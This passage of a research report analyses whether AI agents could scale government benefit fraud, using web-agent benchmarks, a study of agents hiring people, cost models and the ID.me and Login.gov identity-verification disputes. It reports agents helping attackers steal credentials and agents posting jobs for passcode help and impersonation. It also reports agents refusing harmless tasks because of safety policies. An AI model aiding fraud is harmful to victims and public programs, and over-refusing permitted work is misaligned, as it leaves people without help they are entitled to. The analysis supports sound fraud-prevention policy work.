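| More than 400 aid applications shared a few phone numbers | An executive at Socure, which sells identity verification | Scripts or people |
| Fraudsters submit unemployment claims automatically and use AI | State agencies, in a survey | Scripts, and AI of an unknown kind |
| Attacks on government programs use stolen identities more often than synthetic ones | Socure | Nothing about AI, because the figures classify identities |

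Verification companies have useful data because they see attempts across many agencies. But they profit when agencies fear AI fraud, and they decide what to count as an attack. ID.me's unsupported $400 billion estimate is a reason to ask how any company calculated its figure before accepting it. Even an accurate count of AI-generated faces or documents would not show that an AI agent had submitted them, because a person can generate an image and upload it by hand.

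Agencies have a similar problem. A college cannot reliably tell from an essay and a login record whether a hired writer, a person with a chatbot or an agent did the work. The more than 30 digital devices that Kenyan police seized from the suspects in December could provide better evidence of which software the group used and how much of the work the software did without supervision. AI companies can also examine the instructions that users give their models, but only on their own services, so they would miss a group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

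## How far could AI agents scale benefit fraud?

AI agents can already fill in and submit some online applications for a few dollars each, and they can probably answer many written follow-up questions. They can't supply a matching face, the victim's phone or a bank account that will release the money, so a fraud group still has to get those some other way. Cheaper applications are therefore likely to increase attempts much more than losses, unless a program pays out large sums after few checks.

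### What agents can do at each stage

| Stage | What an agent could do alone | What a hired person could add | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Fill in and submit forms, with frequent failures | Set up email and phone accounts | Phone numbers |
| Identity proofing | Enter stolen details and upload generated images | Appear on camera | A face that matches official records, access to the victim's phone or mail |
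| Eligibility check | Answer written questions and draft documents | Phone the agency | A real wage record |
| Payment | Certify every two weeks | Open an account | Accounts in a name the agency and the bank will accept |
| Withdrawal | Order transfers from an account the group controls | Collect cards, withdraw cash, forward money | Accounts that banks don't freeze, people who will take the risk |

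This table is a judgement based on past fraud cases and on tests of ordinary web tasks. None of the tests measured benefit fraud.

The closest test of the application stage is *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight AI models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including booking appointments and submitting job applications. Software blocked each final submission, so no real orders or applications went through. An AI judge compared each attempt with a person's completed version. The table shows four of the eight models. Its last column divides the average cost of a task by the share of tasks completed.

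| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | About $23 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | About $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | About $2.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | About $29 |

A thief with thousands of stolen identities can tolerate an assistant that fails three times out of four, because each failed attempt costs less than a dollar. The same assistant would be useless to the packer in Fresno, who has only one claim. Still, each failure may leave a half-finished claim that the agency can notice, and it may make that identity harder to use again.

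Many of the failures had little to do with reasoning. Websites blocked the agents as bots, and the agents typed and moved the mouse in ways that people don't. Some agents completed most of a task and then stopped before clicking the final button. On 68 of the 153 tasks, every model failed.

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 67.2% overall on WildClawBench, a separate set of 60 agent tasks, at an average of about $0.95 and less than four minutes per task. This suggests that a capable agent can now work for about a dollar a task. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much form filling has improved.

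*ClawBench* doesn't test identity proofing, because Zhang and colleagues removed tasks that required a code sent to a phone or a check of government identification. EDD sends the packer to ID.me at this step. The government's tests of commercial systems suggest that a generated face or license may get past some of these checks, but neither helps with a code sent to the victim's phone or a letter mailed to her home. The Niskanen Center argues that if claimants had to appear in person, fraud would still be possible, but not at scale.

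The eligibility check requires an agent to understand a request and write a reply that fits the rest of the claim. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested related skills with 77 tasks, mostly research, comparison and planning. The best two systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of them. The pass rate across all 23 systems was 32.3%. Even the best systems often lost points for making claims that went beyond the web page they cited. A similar mistake could make a false claimant's story contradict the wage record.

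However, genuine claimants make mistakes too, so an agent's imperfect reply would not stand out. More seriously, an agent can't create a wage history for an invented worker or stop a real employer from telling the agency that an identity-theft victim still works there.

After approval, a script can handle the certification due every two weeks. Agents may make more difference to account takeover, because they can help thieves collect logins. In September 2026, Google reported that attackers had used agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attackers, who had already broken into an organization's cloud systems, combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions. The agents then fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator.

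The case is relevant because a stolen benefits login lets a thief skip the application and the eligibility check, though nothing in SiliconANGLE's article connects those credentials to benefit programs. The thief would still need an account to receive the payment, and software can't easily provide one that a bank won't freeze.

### Hiring people through an online marketplace

An agent that can't appear on camera or open a bank account might pay someone who can. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Software can post a job, choose a worker and manage payment without anyone using the website. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 job posts publicly visible on February 20. They each classified every post independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

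About a third of the posts (99) came through a connection designed for software. People can use such a connection too, so some of these posts may not have come from autonomous agents. But some posting patterns suggest automation, such as one account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. The count could also be too low, because an agent using an ordinary web browser would look like a human user.

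The median pay was $25 per worker. Several posts sought things that a fraud group would need:

| What the post sought | Pay offered | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| New email accounts registered with a phone service | $12 to $15 per worker, for up to 100 workers | 87 on one post, 8 on another |
| Verified accounts on a financial platform | $150 per account | 35 |
| Someone to impersonate a software engineer at interviews and meetings | $60 an hour | 72 on a related post |
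| Help with one-time passcodes | $60 | 79 |

The study doesn't mention benefit fraud, and these posts could have been for other schemes. It is also unclear how many came from agents. The impersonation job, for example, was posted through the ordinary website.

Applications also don't show how much work was completed. The paper's totals for filled places are inconsistent, but its breakdown by type of connection puts them at only 0.8% of the 12,049 on offer. One of the researchers applied for a harmless job following an Instagram page and did the work, but was never accepted or paid. More than half of the posts dated from the launch week, when some users were probably only testing the site. The study is therefore good evidence that people will apply for suspicious work at low pay, but weak evidence that a fraud group could rely on them.

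In the example most relevant to benefit claims, one automated system published seven posts asking workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send back the answer. During the pandemic, fraud groups reportedly paid people to phone unemployment offices, and these posts suggest that software could now assign such calls and collect the results. But a caller impersonating the packer has to answer questions about her, which is much harder than asking when a library opens.

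Hiring also creates risks for the group. Posting to thousands of strangers gives many people a chance to report the group, as the roommate did in the Nebraska student aid case. The marketplace also keeps a record and can screen posts. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 posts, only one of which was harmless. The rules would probably work less well on new posts, because they were written after the posts had been classified and a careful poster could use different words.

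### What AI companies can refuse or detect

AI companies can train models to refuse fraud, screen requests for misuse and suspend accounts. These measures have difficulty catching stolen-identity claims because each request can look innocent. If a thief gives an agent a worker's details and asks it to file her claim, the request is the same one she might make herself. A company is more likely to notice one user filing claims for hundreds of people, although an organization that helps the unemployed might do that too.

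Stricter refusals would affect genuine claimants. Zhang and colleagues found that safety policies led some agents to refuse harmless tasks with real consequences, and GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 attempts early. This caution already makes agents less useful for the forms people might most want help with. None of the tasks was fraudulent, so the results don't show how often models refuse a false claim.

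Monitoring has had some success against other misuse. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks how attackers use AI, wrote that it used its findings to disrupt malicious activity and strengthen Google's models and the classifiers that screen for misuse. Google also disabled assets tied to an alleged espionage group's effort to design an automated hacking system with its Gemini model. According to SiliconANGLE, the espionage group got no further than trying to build the system. This success may not carry over to benefit fraud, because a request to fill in an unemployment form is much less suspicious than a request to build a hacking system.

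As of its September report, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. This may already be out of date, because in November Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems.

Most of these controls don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can train such a model to refuse to help with fraud, but can't monitor or suspend people who run it on their own machines. Google suspects that an espionage group ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which would have kept its requests away from the companies that monitor commercial models.

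Fraudsters can use an open-weight model without getting much worse results. GLM-5, an open-weight model, completed 24.2% of the *ClawBench* tasks at less than a tenth of the cost of the best commercial model, which completed 33.3%. Refusals and account bans by large AI companies can stop careless users and provide evidence for investigators, but they probably can't stop an organized group from automating its paperwork.

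### A simple cost model

Suppose each attempted claim costs a fraud group *c* dollars and has a probability *p* of paying *B* dollars. The group's expected profit per attempt is *pB − c*, so it breaks even when *p = c/B*. The numbers below are illustrative and based on a payout of $3,000.

| Cost per attempt | Break-even chance of payment | Expected profit if 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
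| $60 | 2% | A loss of $30 |
| $3 | 0.1% | A gain of $27 |

An agency that stops 99% of false claims makes fraud unprofitable for a group that spends $60 on each attempt. If the cost falls to $3, the fraud becomes profitable. To make it unprofitable again, the agency would have to stop more than 99.9% of false claims or cut the payout to less than $300. Checks that strict could reject many genuine claimants. The virtual camera detector described earlier rejected most genuine users when it was that strict.

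Two of the federal cases described earlier show where the cost per attempt would matter. Dividing the money received by the number of filings gives an estimate of *pB*. The last two columns subtract the illustrative costs, which are not what the defendants spent.

| Scheme | Average received per filing | Result at $60 per attempt | Result at $3 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawal's tax refunds | $10 | A loss of $50 | A gain of $7 |
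| Rufai's tax refunds | $135 | A gain of $75 | A gain of $132 |
| Lawal and Ambali's unemployment claims | About $1,590 | A gain of about $1,530 | A gain of about $1,590 |

Cheaper attempts would have made almost no difference to the unemployment scheme, which was already very profitable. They would have turned Lawal's tax fraud from a loss into a small gain. Even if each return had cost only $3, his 3,000 returns would have netted about $21,000. To make $1 million at that rate, he would have needed more than 140,000 returns, which would have given the IRS many more chances to notice.

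The $3 figure is close to what GLM-5 cost per completed task in *ClawBench*, but it doesn't include a receiving account. Suppose an account costs $150, the price offered on the hiring marketplace. If the group needs an account only after a claim is approved, the break-even chance at $3 per attempt stays at about 0.1%. If it needs a new account for every attempt, using agents lowers the total cost per attempt only from $210 to $153, and the break-even chance from 7% to 5.1%. Agents would then cut the group's costs by a much smaller share, because most of the cost would be the account, which they can't make cheaper.

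Groups probably fall between these extremes. Scattered Canary's 174 known claims in Washington and 47 known card accounts suggest the group used each account for several claims, though investigators may have missed some accounts. Reusing accounts lowers costs but gives the agency and the bank a pattern to search for.

The model also treats the chance of payment as fixed, but agents could raise it. A group that ignores requests for information loses every claim that receives one. If an agent's replies to these requests raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, the expected payout per attempt would rise by $60, slightly more than the $57 saved by cutting the cost of filing from $60 to $3.

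### What limits total losses

A low break-even point makes more attempts worthwhile, but the total a group can steal also depends on how many identities it has, how many payments its accounts can receive, how much each claim pays and how quickly the agency reacts.

The next table uses illustrative numbers for a hypothetical group whose accounts can receive 1,000 payments before banks close them. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and the group uses each identity once. People file 1,000 claims a day and agents file 20,000.

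| Scenario | Claims filed | Claims approved | Total stolen | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People file for 14 days with 20,000 identities | 14,000 | 140 | $420,000 | Reaction time and filing speed |
| Agents file with the same 20,000 identities | 20,000 | 200 | $600,000 | Identities |
| Agents file for 14 days with 1 million identities | 280,000 | 2,800 | $3 million | Accounts |
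| The same, but the agency reacts in 2 days | 40,000 | 400 | $1.2 million | Reaction time |
| Agents file for 14 days, but each claim pays only $600 | 280,000 | 2,800 | $600,000 | Accounts and the payment limit |

In the second scenario, agents file 20 times as fast as people but steal only 43% more, because they run out of identities after one day. With far more identities, the group gets more claims approved than it can collect payment on. Agents greatly increase losses only if the other limits are also loose.

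The supply of identities is probably the loosest limit, because stolen records are cheap and plentiful, though fewer are usable. For regular unemployment insurance, the victim must have a recent wage record, and a fraudulent claim is more likely to succeed if she hasn't already claimed and her employer is slow to respond. Another thief may also have already used her identity, which should become more common if agents let every group file more claims.

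The need for bank accounts to receive the stolen money seems to be a tighter limit. Banks returned much of the money stolen from Washington, and the Nebraska defendant allegedly kept a large share of what he received, which would be surprising if accounts were easy to get. However, the Florida group was already opening bank accounts automatically before the pandemic. If agents could do this reliably despite banks' identity checks, they would remove one of the main reasons to expect modest losses.

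Fraud that requires a physical step is harder to automate. For example, a chip makes a benefit card harder to copy, however cheap AI becomes. The State of California's *How California Leads the Nation in Preventing Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* reports that theft from the state's food and cash benefit cards fell by 83% in one year after it introduced cards with chips. The page promotes the state's record and also credits AI fraud detection and police work, so the chips may explain only part of the fall.

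A program that pays every two weeks limits what a thief can collect before the agency notices a problem, but a large first payment removes that protection. Washington lost about $40 million a day during its two worst weeks in May 2020, so if the agency had reacted even a few days earlier, it could have saved far more than any plausible change in the cost of filing would have.

Attackers may now move faster than they did in 2020. Morris points out in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that defenders benefit from the time attackers take to move between tasks, and that agents shorten those pauses. A fraud group could use agents to respond quickly when a state changes a form or asks for a new document.

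Agencies are also trying to work faster. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports that the IRS is testing an agentic tool to help staff with routine work after its systems flag a possible fraud case. The tool could shorten the wait for a decision, including for genuine taxpayers who are flagged, but it would not help much with fraud that the agency fails to flag. FedScoop's *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is 'all about prevention' and collaboration* (2026) reports that technology officials at the Treasury and two other federal financial bodies believe collaboration has kept agencies ahead of AI-assisted fraud. These officials are judging their own work, though, and banking agencies may be better prepared than a state unemployment office.

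### The case for a large increase

AI agents could greatly increase benefit fraud by replacing the people fraudsters need to handle claims after filing. Hiring people to type applications was cheap even in 2020, but whoever deals with the agency afterward has to keep track of each claim and answer unexpected questions. Agents could also let someone with little experience run a scheme that used to require several specialists. Many more people might then try it, and each would bring their own accounts and contacts, so the limits on one group would not cap the total.

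Overloading state offices could make this worse by raising the chance that a false claim is paid. If every office received ten times as many false claims, staff would have less time to check each one. They might approve a larger share of them, or delay all claimants while they caught up. Agencies also react separately, so a group that one state blocks can move on to another.

These arguments are stronger evidence for more attempts and delays than for much larger losses, which would depend on the new groups also being able to collect the money. A beginner with an agent and a list of stolen names still has no money mules, and the marketplace study gives little reason to think that the beginner could reliably hire them. More groups would also compete for the same accounts, which could raise their price.

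The record so far fits this more limited view. Scripts had already made it easy to apply to California's community colleges, but most of the suspect applications apparently didn't lead to a payment. Agents could do better than scripts at the later stages, so the risk may be greater than past results suggest. But a tenfold rise in applications is much more plausible than a tenfold rise in losses, at least while the program keeps its usual checks.

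### Normal times and emergency programs

The balance is different in an emergency program, where the chance of payment and the payout can both be much higher. The illustrative comparison below assumes that a regular program pays a thief $300 a week for two weeks before detecting the fraud. It uses the $5,240 first payment calculated earlier for a backdated PUA claim as the emergency program's payout.

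| | Regular program | Emergency program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment | 1% | 20% |
| Payout | $600 | $5,240 |
| Expected profit at $60 per attempt | A loss of $54 | A gain of $988 |
| Expected profit at $3 per attempt | A gain of $3 | A gain of $1,045 |

In the regular program, cheaper attempts turn fraud from a loss into a small profit. To make $1 million, a group would still need more than 300,000 attempts and would have to collect payment on about 3,300 of them. In the emergency program, the same saving raises the profit per attempt by only about 6%, because fraud was already extremely profitable.

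An emergency program as open as Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) could suffer huge losses even without agents, as Washington State did when fraud groups hired people to type applications. Agents would increase losses most in a program that pays large sums but asks follow-up questions, because a script can't answer those questions and people can answer only a limited number. Agents could also help fraud groups adapt when a program tightens its rules partway through.

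Emergencies also weaken the other limits on fraud. A sudden rise in claims is normally a useful warning, but in a recession millions of genuine claims arrive at once and can hide the false ones. Staff are overworked, and politicians want payments to go out quickly. Banks receive large numbers of unfamiliar government payments, so a suspicious one is less obvious.

Decisions made before the emergency therefore matter more than the price of an AI agent. Weidinger (2026) argues in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* that the government should design its data sharing to cover temporary recession programs as well as permanent ones. A state could then check wages or death records from a program's first week instead of setting up access while it pays claims. Many states took months to start checking identification for PUA in 2020, while a fraud group using agents might need only hours to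 adjust to each new check.

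## Why was remote identity verification by ID.me and Login.gov disputed?

When government offices closed in 2020, many states hired ID.me, a private company, to check unemployment claimants' identities online. The federal government already ran a similar service, Login.gov, but it did not meet the federal standard for verifying identity, and the agency that ran it misled its customers about that.

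The disputes over ID.me and Login.gov concern whether their checks accept genuine people and stop impostors, what happens to people's faces and personal data, whether access to a public benefit should depend on a company, and whether the services described themselves honestly. These issues are easy to confuse. ID.me probably helped California process claims faster, but that doesn't excuse its false statement about facial recognition, nor does the statement show that its checks failed.

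### Why states hired ID.me

In an April 2022 letter to two House committees, ID.me's lawyers wrote that states had few other ways to verify identity (ID.me, 2022). Offices where people could show identification were closed or had short hours. Older online checks relied on credit information that thieves could easily obtain, and an estimated 26 million Americans had no credit history. Manual review often took weeks or months.

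ID.me compared a selfie with an identity document and searched financial and telecommunications records. It said 85% to 90% of the people it verified finished this automated check in minutes. The rest had a video call with an ID.me employee.

Florida and Georgia first tried the service on claims that their own systems had flagged as possible fraud. The table uses the company's figures.

| | Florida, from July 2020 | Georgia, from August 2020 |
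|---|---|---|
| Flagged claimants notified | About 52,000 | About 78,000 |
| Tried to verify | About 13,500 (26%) | About 19,000 (24%) |
| Succeeded | About 11,600 (86% of those who tried) | Over 14,000 (about 74% of those who tried) |

In Florida, people who had been waiting for staff to review their claims were cleared within 24 hours if they passed verification. But about three quarters of those notified in each state never tried to verify their identity. Many were probably thieves with little hope of passing, but some may have been genuine claimants, and ID.me's letter doesn't mention any follow-up. The pilots are therefore good evidence that the service cleared people quickly but weak evidence of how much fraud it stopped.

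More states signed up, and by the end of February 2022 ID.me had verified nearly 10 million people seeking unemployment benefits. Its government clients paid only when someone verified successfully or logged in. ID.me argued that this aligned its interests with theirs. The arrangement gives the company a reason to help people pass verification, but it earns nothing directly from stopping a thief.

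### How much did it achieve in California?

California's Legislative Analyst's Office credited ID.me with two major improvements: EDD could automate more claims, and thieves could no longer successfully claim benefits with stolen identities.

The evidence for faster processing is fairly strong. Between March and September 2020, EDD flagged nearly half of claims for manual review. After it introduced ID.me, it processed more than 90% automatically, according to the state audit covered in LAist's *State Audit Finds California's Unemployment Department Failed To Plan For A Recession*. EDD's other main change that autumn, ending automatic backdating, couldn't have verified identities, but it could have reduced the number of suspicious claims that staff had to review, so ID.me may not account for all of the improvement.

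The auditor also found that 20% of the people who tried ID.me couldn't verify their identity with it, though an unknown number of them were identity thieves. Some genuine claimants may also have given up before EDD counted them as applicants, in which case the 90% figure would leave out the people with the worst experience.

The evidence on fraud is much weaker, because new PUA applications were already falling when EDD added ID.me, after it had made other changes. The Legislative Analyst's Office wrote that the continued decline suggests ID.me "may have further reduced" fraud. That is reasonable, but it doesn't support the same report's stronger claim that thieves could no longer succeed. A better test would compare states that introduced ID.me at different times and measure payments to impostors as well as applications.

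Despite these benefits, the Legislative Analyst's Office recommended in February 2022 that the legislature withhold action on extending ID.me's contract. It argued that hiring ID.me had made sense when 1.7 million claims were waiting, but that the emergency was over. It wanted EDD to assess the harms and look for a similarly automated method that didn't scan faces.

### Comparing one face with many

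ID.me used two kinds of face comparison. *One-to-one* matching checks an applicant's selfie against the photo on their license, while *one-to-many* matching searches for their face among stored images of other people. ID.me called its one-to-many search Duplicate Face Detection and used it to find one person verifying under several names. One-to-one matching misses this kind of fraud because a thief who puts his own photo on a dozen forged licenses will match all of them.

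In a press release on January 24, 2022, ID.me (2022) said that it did not use one-to-many facial recognition, which it called "more complex and problematic". Two days later its chief executive, Blake Hall, acknowledged on LinkedIn that it did, according to CyberScoop's *ID.me CEO backtracks on claims company doesn't use powerful facial recognition tech*.

Hall said the search covered selfies tied to government programs that organized crime had targeted. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *ID.me says it uses more powerful facial recognition than previously claimed* (2022), he stressed that it was internal and didn't involve any outside or government database. Searching ID.me's own users is less intrusive than searching police photographs, but the press release was still false because it had denied one-to-many matching of any kind. Calling the search "duplicate face detection" doesn't change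 this, since experts cited by the House Oversight Committee (2022) said that term has the same technical definition as one-to-many matching.

In May 2022 a group of senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate ID.me's statements. In a letter quoted by Krebs on Security (2022), they alleged that the company edited many blog posts and white papers within days of Hall's admission. They also cited media reports that the correction followed pressure from employees.

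According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, ID.me made these searches without its clients' knowledge, though that may not be true of every client. ID.me later gave the House committees messages it had exchanged with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about duplicate face detection, but any sent after the admission would not show that the IRS already knew about the searches.

One-to-many matching also becomes more likely to produce a false match as the number of stored faces grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*. A one-to-one check makes one comparison, while a search of *N* faces makes *N*. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in the search is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *Nf* when *Nf* is small.

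The federal standard allows at most one false match in 10,000 face comparisons. At that rate, searching 10 million faces would produce about 1,000 false matches for every honest applicant, so a search needs a far stricter threshold. Even at one in a billion, about 1% of honest applicants would match a stranger. These numbers are illustrative, and relatives who look alike would increase the number of false matches.

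ID.me said the search flagged only a "very small percentage" of users, who could still verify by video call or another route. It also said only a trained employee could make the final decision to refuse someone. For an honest claimant, a false match therefore meant a delay and possibly a long wait for the call.

### The tax agency's retreat and return

The IRS had planned to require taxpayers to use ID.me to access their online accounts by mid-2022. After the backlash in January, it announced in February that it would move away from third-party facial recognition. FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has 'disproportionately high' false rejection rates* reports that the IRS committed to using Login.gov instead.

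Two weeks after announcing its retreat, the IRS decided to keep ID.me but let taxpayers verify their identity in a live video interview without facial recognition. ID.me also agreed to delete selfies and biometric data automatically within 24 hours of a successful check.

Other ID.me users had less protection, because the company could keep their data for up to three years after they closed their accounts. Earlier versions of its policy had allowed it to keep biometric data for seven years. These users could ask ID.me to delete their selfies, and the company said it did so within seven days unless it needed the images for legal reasons or to prevent fraud.

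The IRS arrangement showed that ID.me could verify people without keeping their selfies for years. But deleting selfies quickly makes duplicates harder to detect, so an agency has to give up some privacy or some duplicate detection. If an impostor passes and ID.me deletes his selfie the next day, a later search can't reveal that he has used the same face before.

The move to Login.gov went slowly. It was still in trouble in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov deployment at US tax agency still on rocky ground*. Meanwhile, the IRS renewed its partnership with ID.me. *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS awarded ID.me a contract worth more than $1 billion in January 2026 without competitive bidding. The IRS says taxpayers can now use either service.

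### Hours of waiting for a video call

The House committees published their findings on ID.me in November 2022. The evidence on waiting times is strong because the committees' Democratic chairs used the company's own records. In April 2021 the average wait for a video call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked unemployment claimants. It was nearly six hours in Washington State and nearly ten in North Dakota.

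The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis estimated that potentially hundreds of thousands of unemployed people had to make these calls. The number may have been higher, roughly 1 million to 1.5 million, if 10% to 15% of the nearly 10 million claimants ID.me verified needed a call.

The committees' release says these users failed the automated facial recognition. ID.me's letter describes them more broadly as people who didn't complete the automated check, which also searched financial and phone records. A claimant could need a call because she had recently changed her name or had no credit history, even if the software matched her face correctly. The 10% to 15% figure therefore doesn't measure how often face matching wrongly rejected people.

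A long queue is especially hard on someone without a reliable device. In 2021 about 15% of American adults had no smartphone and 23% had no desktop or laptop. If the packer in Fresno uses a library computer, she may have to leave the queue before an employee answers. Appointments would have solved this, but ID.me had stopped offering them because it decided they were "hindering efficiency". The Department of Labor's inspector general also warned that states' use of such contractors raised concerns about equitable access and the handling of biometric data.

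New Jersey's average wait was only six minutes. The chairs pointed out that the state had also hired another company to check people in person, which could have shortened the queue. But ID.me wrote that its own in-person service in New Jersey, run with a partner called Sterling Identity, began in November 2021. If the chairs meant that service, it can't explain the short waits seven months earlier.

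Besides disputing ID.me's $400 billion fraud estimate, the chairs accused the company of misleading the IRS. At a meeting in April 2021, while the IRS was considering a contract, the company said its video wait was "about 2 hours as of today". The chairs compared this with averages for the whole month, which were above four hours in 14 states, including California, Texas and Florida. Because those were monthly averages, the two-hour figure may have been true that day, but an IRS official who heard only that figure would probably have thought the service was coping much better than it was.

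ID.me replied that it regretted the long waits and had since hired more staff, CyberScoop reported. In its earlier letter, the company had argued that its online checks were meant to supplement the states' own methods and that it had urged states to offer checks in person, by mail and by phone. So states share the blame if they left claimants with no practical alternative.

### Login.gov and the federal standard

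The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, launched Login.gov in 2017 to let people use one account for many government websites. For agencies that also needed proof of identity, Login.gov checked an applicant's personal details, identity document and phone number with outside data companies. Unlike ID.me, it did not compare the applicant's face with the document, so a thief with the packer's stolen license might pass without showing his own face.

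GSA objected to the accuracy of face matching. According to FedScoop, the agency wrote in its 2022 equity plan that widely used systems often rejected African Americans and other people of color at disproportionately high rates. GSA had found similar problems in its own tests of major commercial products.

This was a serious reason not to use facial recognition software, but it did not justify GSA's claim to meet the standard. The 2017 version required services at identity assurance level 2 (IAL2) to compare applicants with the photo on their identification. It allowed a person to make the comparison, so GSA could have complied without facial recognition. GSA eventually piloted in-person checks with the Postal Service and completed the pilot in March 2024.

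GSA instead sold a service that didn't comply. In March 2023 its inspector general found that GSA had misled its customers by failing to tell them, as summarized in GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) describes how this happened:

- In 2019 GSA's chief information officer stated that Login.gov could support IAL2.
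- In 2020 Login.gov officials learned that IAL2 service was not available, but they kept charging agencies for it.
- In 2021 Login.gov received about $187 million from a federal technology fund, partly to strengthen its defences against fraud.
- In February 2022 GSA told customers that the service did not comply, and continued to bill them.
- By May 2022 it had billed IAL2 customers more than $10 million.

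At a House hearing, GSA official Sonny Hashmi called Login.gov's misrepresentations "absolutely unacceptable", according to MeriTalk. They were arguably more dishonest than ID.me's denial, because agencies used the IAL2 label to decide how much protection they were buying, and officials at the publicly owned Login.gov had known for about two years that the label was wrong.

GSA then corrected its websites and worked on a remote check that would comply. By July 2024, Login.gov still lacked independent certification at IAL2. Of the 24 large federal agencies GAO surveyed, 21 used its identity proofing anyway. Twelve agencies named non-compliance as a problem, while 16 said the service had improved their operations.

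GSA has since adopted face matching. *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GSA added mobile driver's licenses and expanded its biometric defences against deepfakes. The standard, however, no longer requires a face comparison at IAL2.

### Who should control access?

An applicant who can't get past ID.me's identity check may never reach the official who decides whether she qualifies for unemployment benefits. Kuttner (2026), in *Identity Crisis*, argues that access to public agencies is a basic public function and objects to giving it to a "for-profit monopoly".

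Calling ID.me a national monopoly is an exaggeration. By 2026 it had contracts with at least 20 federal and 50 state agencies, while Login.gov had more than 180 million users across 54 agencies and states. These counts don't show market share, because many people use both services and some Login.gov accounts don't involve an identity check. ID.me's 86 million users in April 2022 also included people who had joined for shopping discounts. But national competition doesn't help a claimant whose state offers only ID.me.

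Federal policy now favours Login.gov. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, issued on August 31, 2026, the White House budget director ordered federal agencies to offer Login.gov on public websites where people sign in (Vought, 2026). Agencies have one year to add it to services the budget office has designated as high-impact, and two years for the rest. They must also use Login.gov for identity proofing unless it doesn't meet a particular service's needs.

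The order allows an agency to keep ID.me or another provider for people whom Login.gov can't serve well, such as young people with few official records, or to avoid burdening a large group of existing users. But the agency must make Login.gov the default for new accounts where possible and phase out providers that don't fit these exceptions. The order does not bind state unemployment agencies, so EDD can keep sending the packer to ID.me.

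Within two months, the Treasury made ID.me mandatory for TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem US savings bonds. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Treasury to reconsider, or at least to wait until after the 2027 tax deadline. They argued that many bondholders are older people who may struggle with the change, and that no one should have to give a company sensitive data when a secure government service exists. According to Bracken, ID.me replied that it has "consistently outperformed alternatives" on customer service, access and fraud. The company also said it doesn't share biometric data with TreasuryDirect or compare it with outside databases.

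The senators' argument is stronger than it would have been in 2021, when Login.gov did not meet the IAL2 standard. They now say that it does and that it offers in-person checks at post offices. But Login.gov also sends personal data to private companies, so choosing it does not exclude them. The main difference is that a public agency chooses the companies and answers to Congress for the result.

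When many programs share a single government login system, a security failure could affect many of them at once. GAO has criticized Login.gov for not fully carrying out its policy on testing backup data, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*.

The order requires agencies to monitor how their identity services perform, and suggests measuring how many people pass, how many give up and how long verification takes. For high-impact services, agencies must report user numbers and performance for Login.gov and any other provider by the end of February 2028. Those reports could allow a direct comparison between Login.gov and ID.me, but the order does not require anyone to publish them.

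## Which legitimate claimants do fraud checks shut out?

Fraud checks kept genuine claimants from their benefits. Some people waited hours for an ID.me video call. Others waited weeks for money because a middle initial didn't match, or couldn't correct a mistake because nobody answered the phone. Blind people and people without internet access face extra barriers, but a check can also reject large numbers of ordinary claimants, especially when few applicants are thieves.

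Agencies seldom publish how many genuine people they turn away, so most of the evidence comes from audits, lawsuits and tests.

### California's manual reviews

Before California hired ID.me, EDD's manual identity checks found only one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff flagged. Richardson and Pahlka (2020), who led the governor's review team, concluded in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* that these checks slowed service without catching fraud.

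Many of the mismatches were trivial. According to the California Senate's summary of the team's recommendations (2020), EDD was checking a disproportionate number of claims for fraud because of details such as the length of a name or an added middle initial. If the packer in Fresno gave her middle initial and her Social Security record lacked it, her claim could be held for a fraud check that a thief who copied her record exactly might avoid.

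Before the pandemic, EDD averaged 2,312 manual claims a day and paid 80% of them within 21 days. By late August 2020, it was sending about 24,000 claims a day to staff for manual processing. Claims in the resulting backlog waited at least three weeks and often several months, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

*Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2020) reports that EDD sent more than 1.3 million claims to manual identity checks in the early summer alone. If the one-in-500 ratio held for all of them, staff found about 2,600 fraudulent claims and delayed nearly 1.3 million others. Staff may have missed some fraud among the delayed claims, but most were probably genuine.

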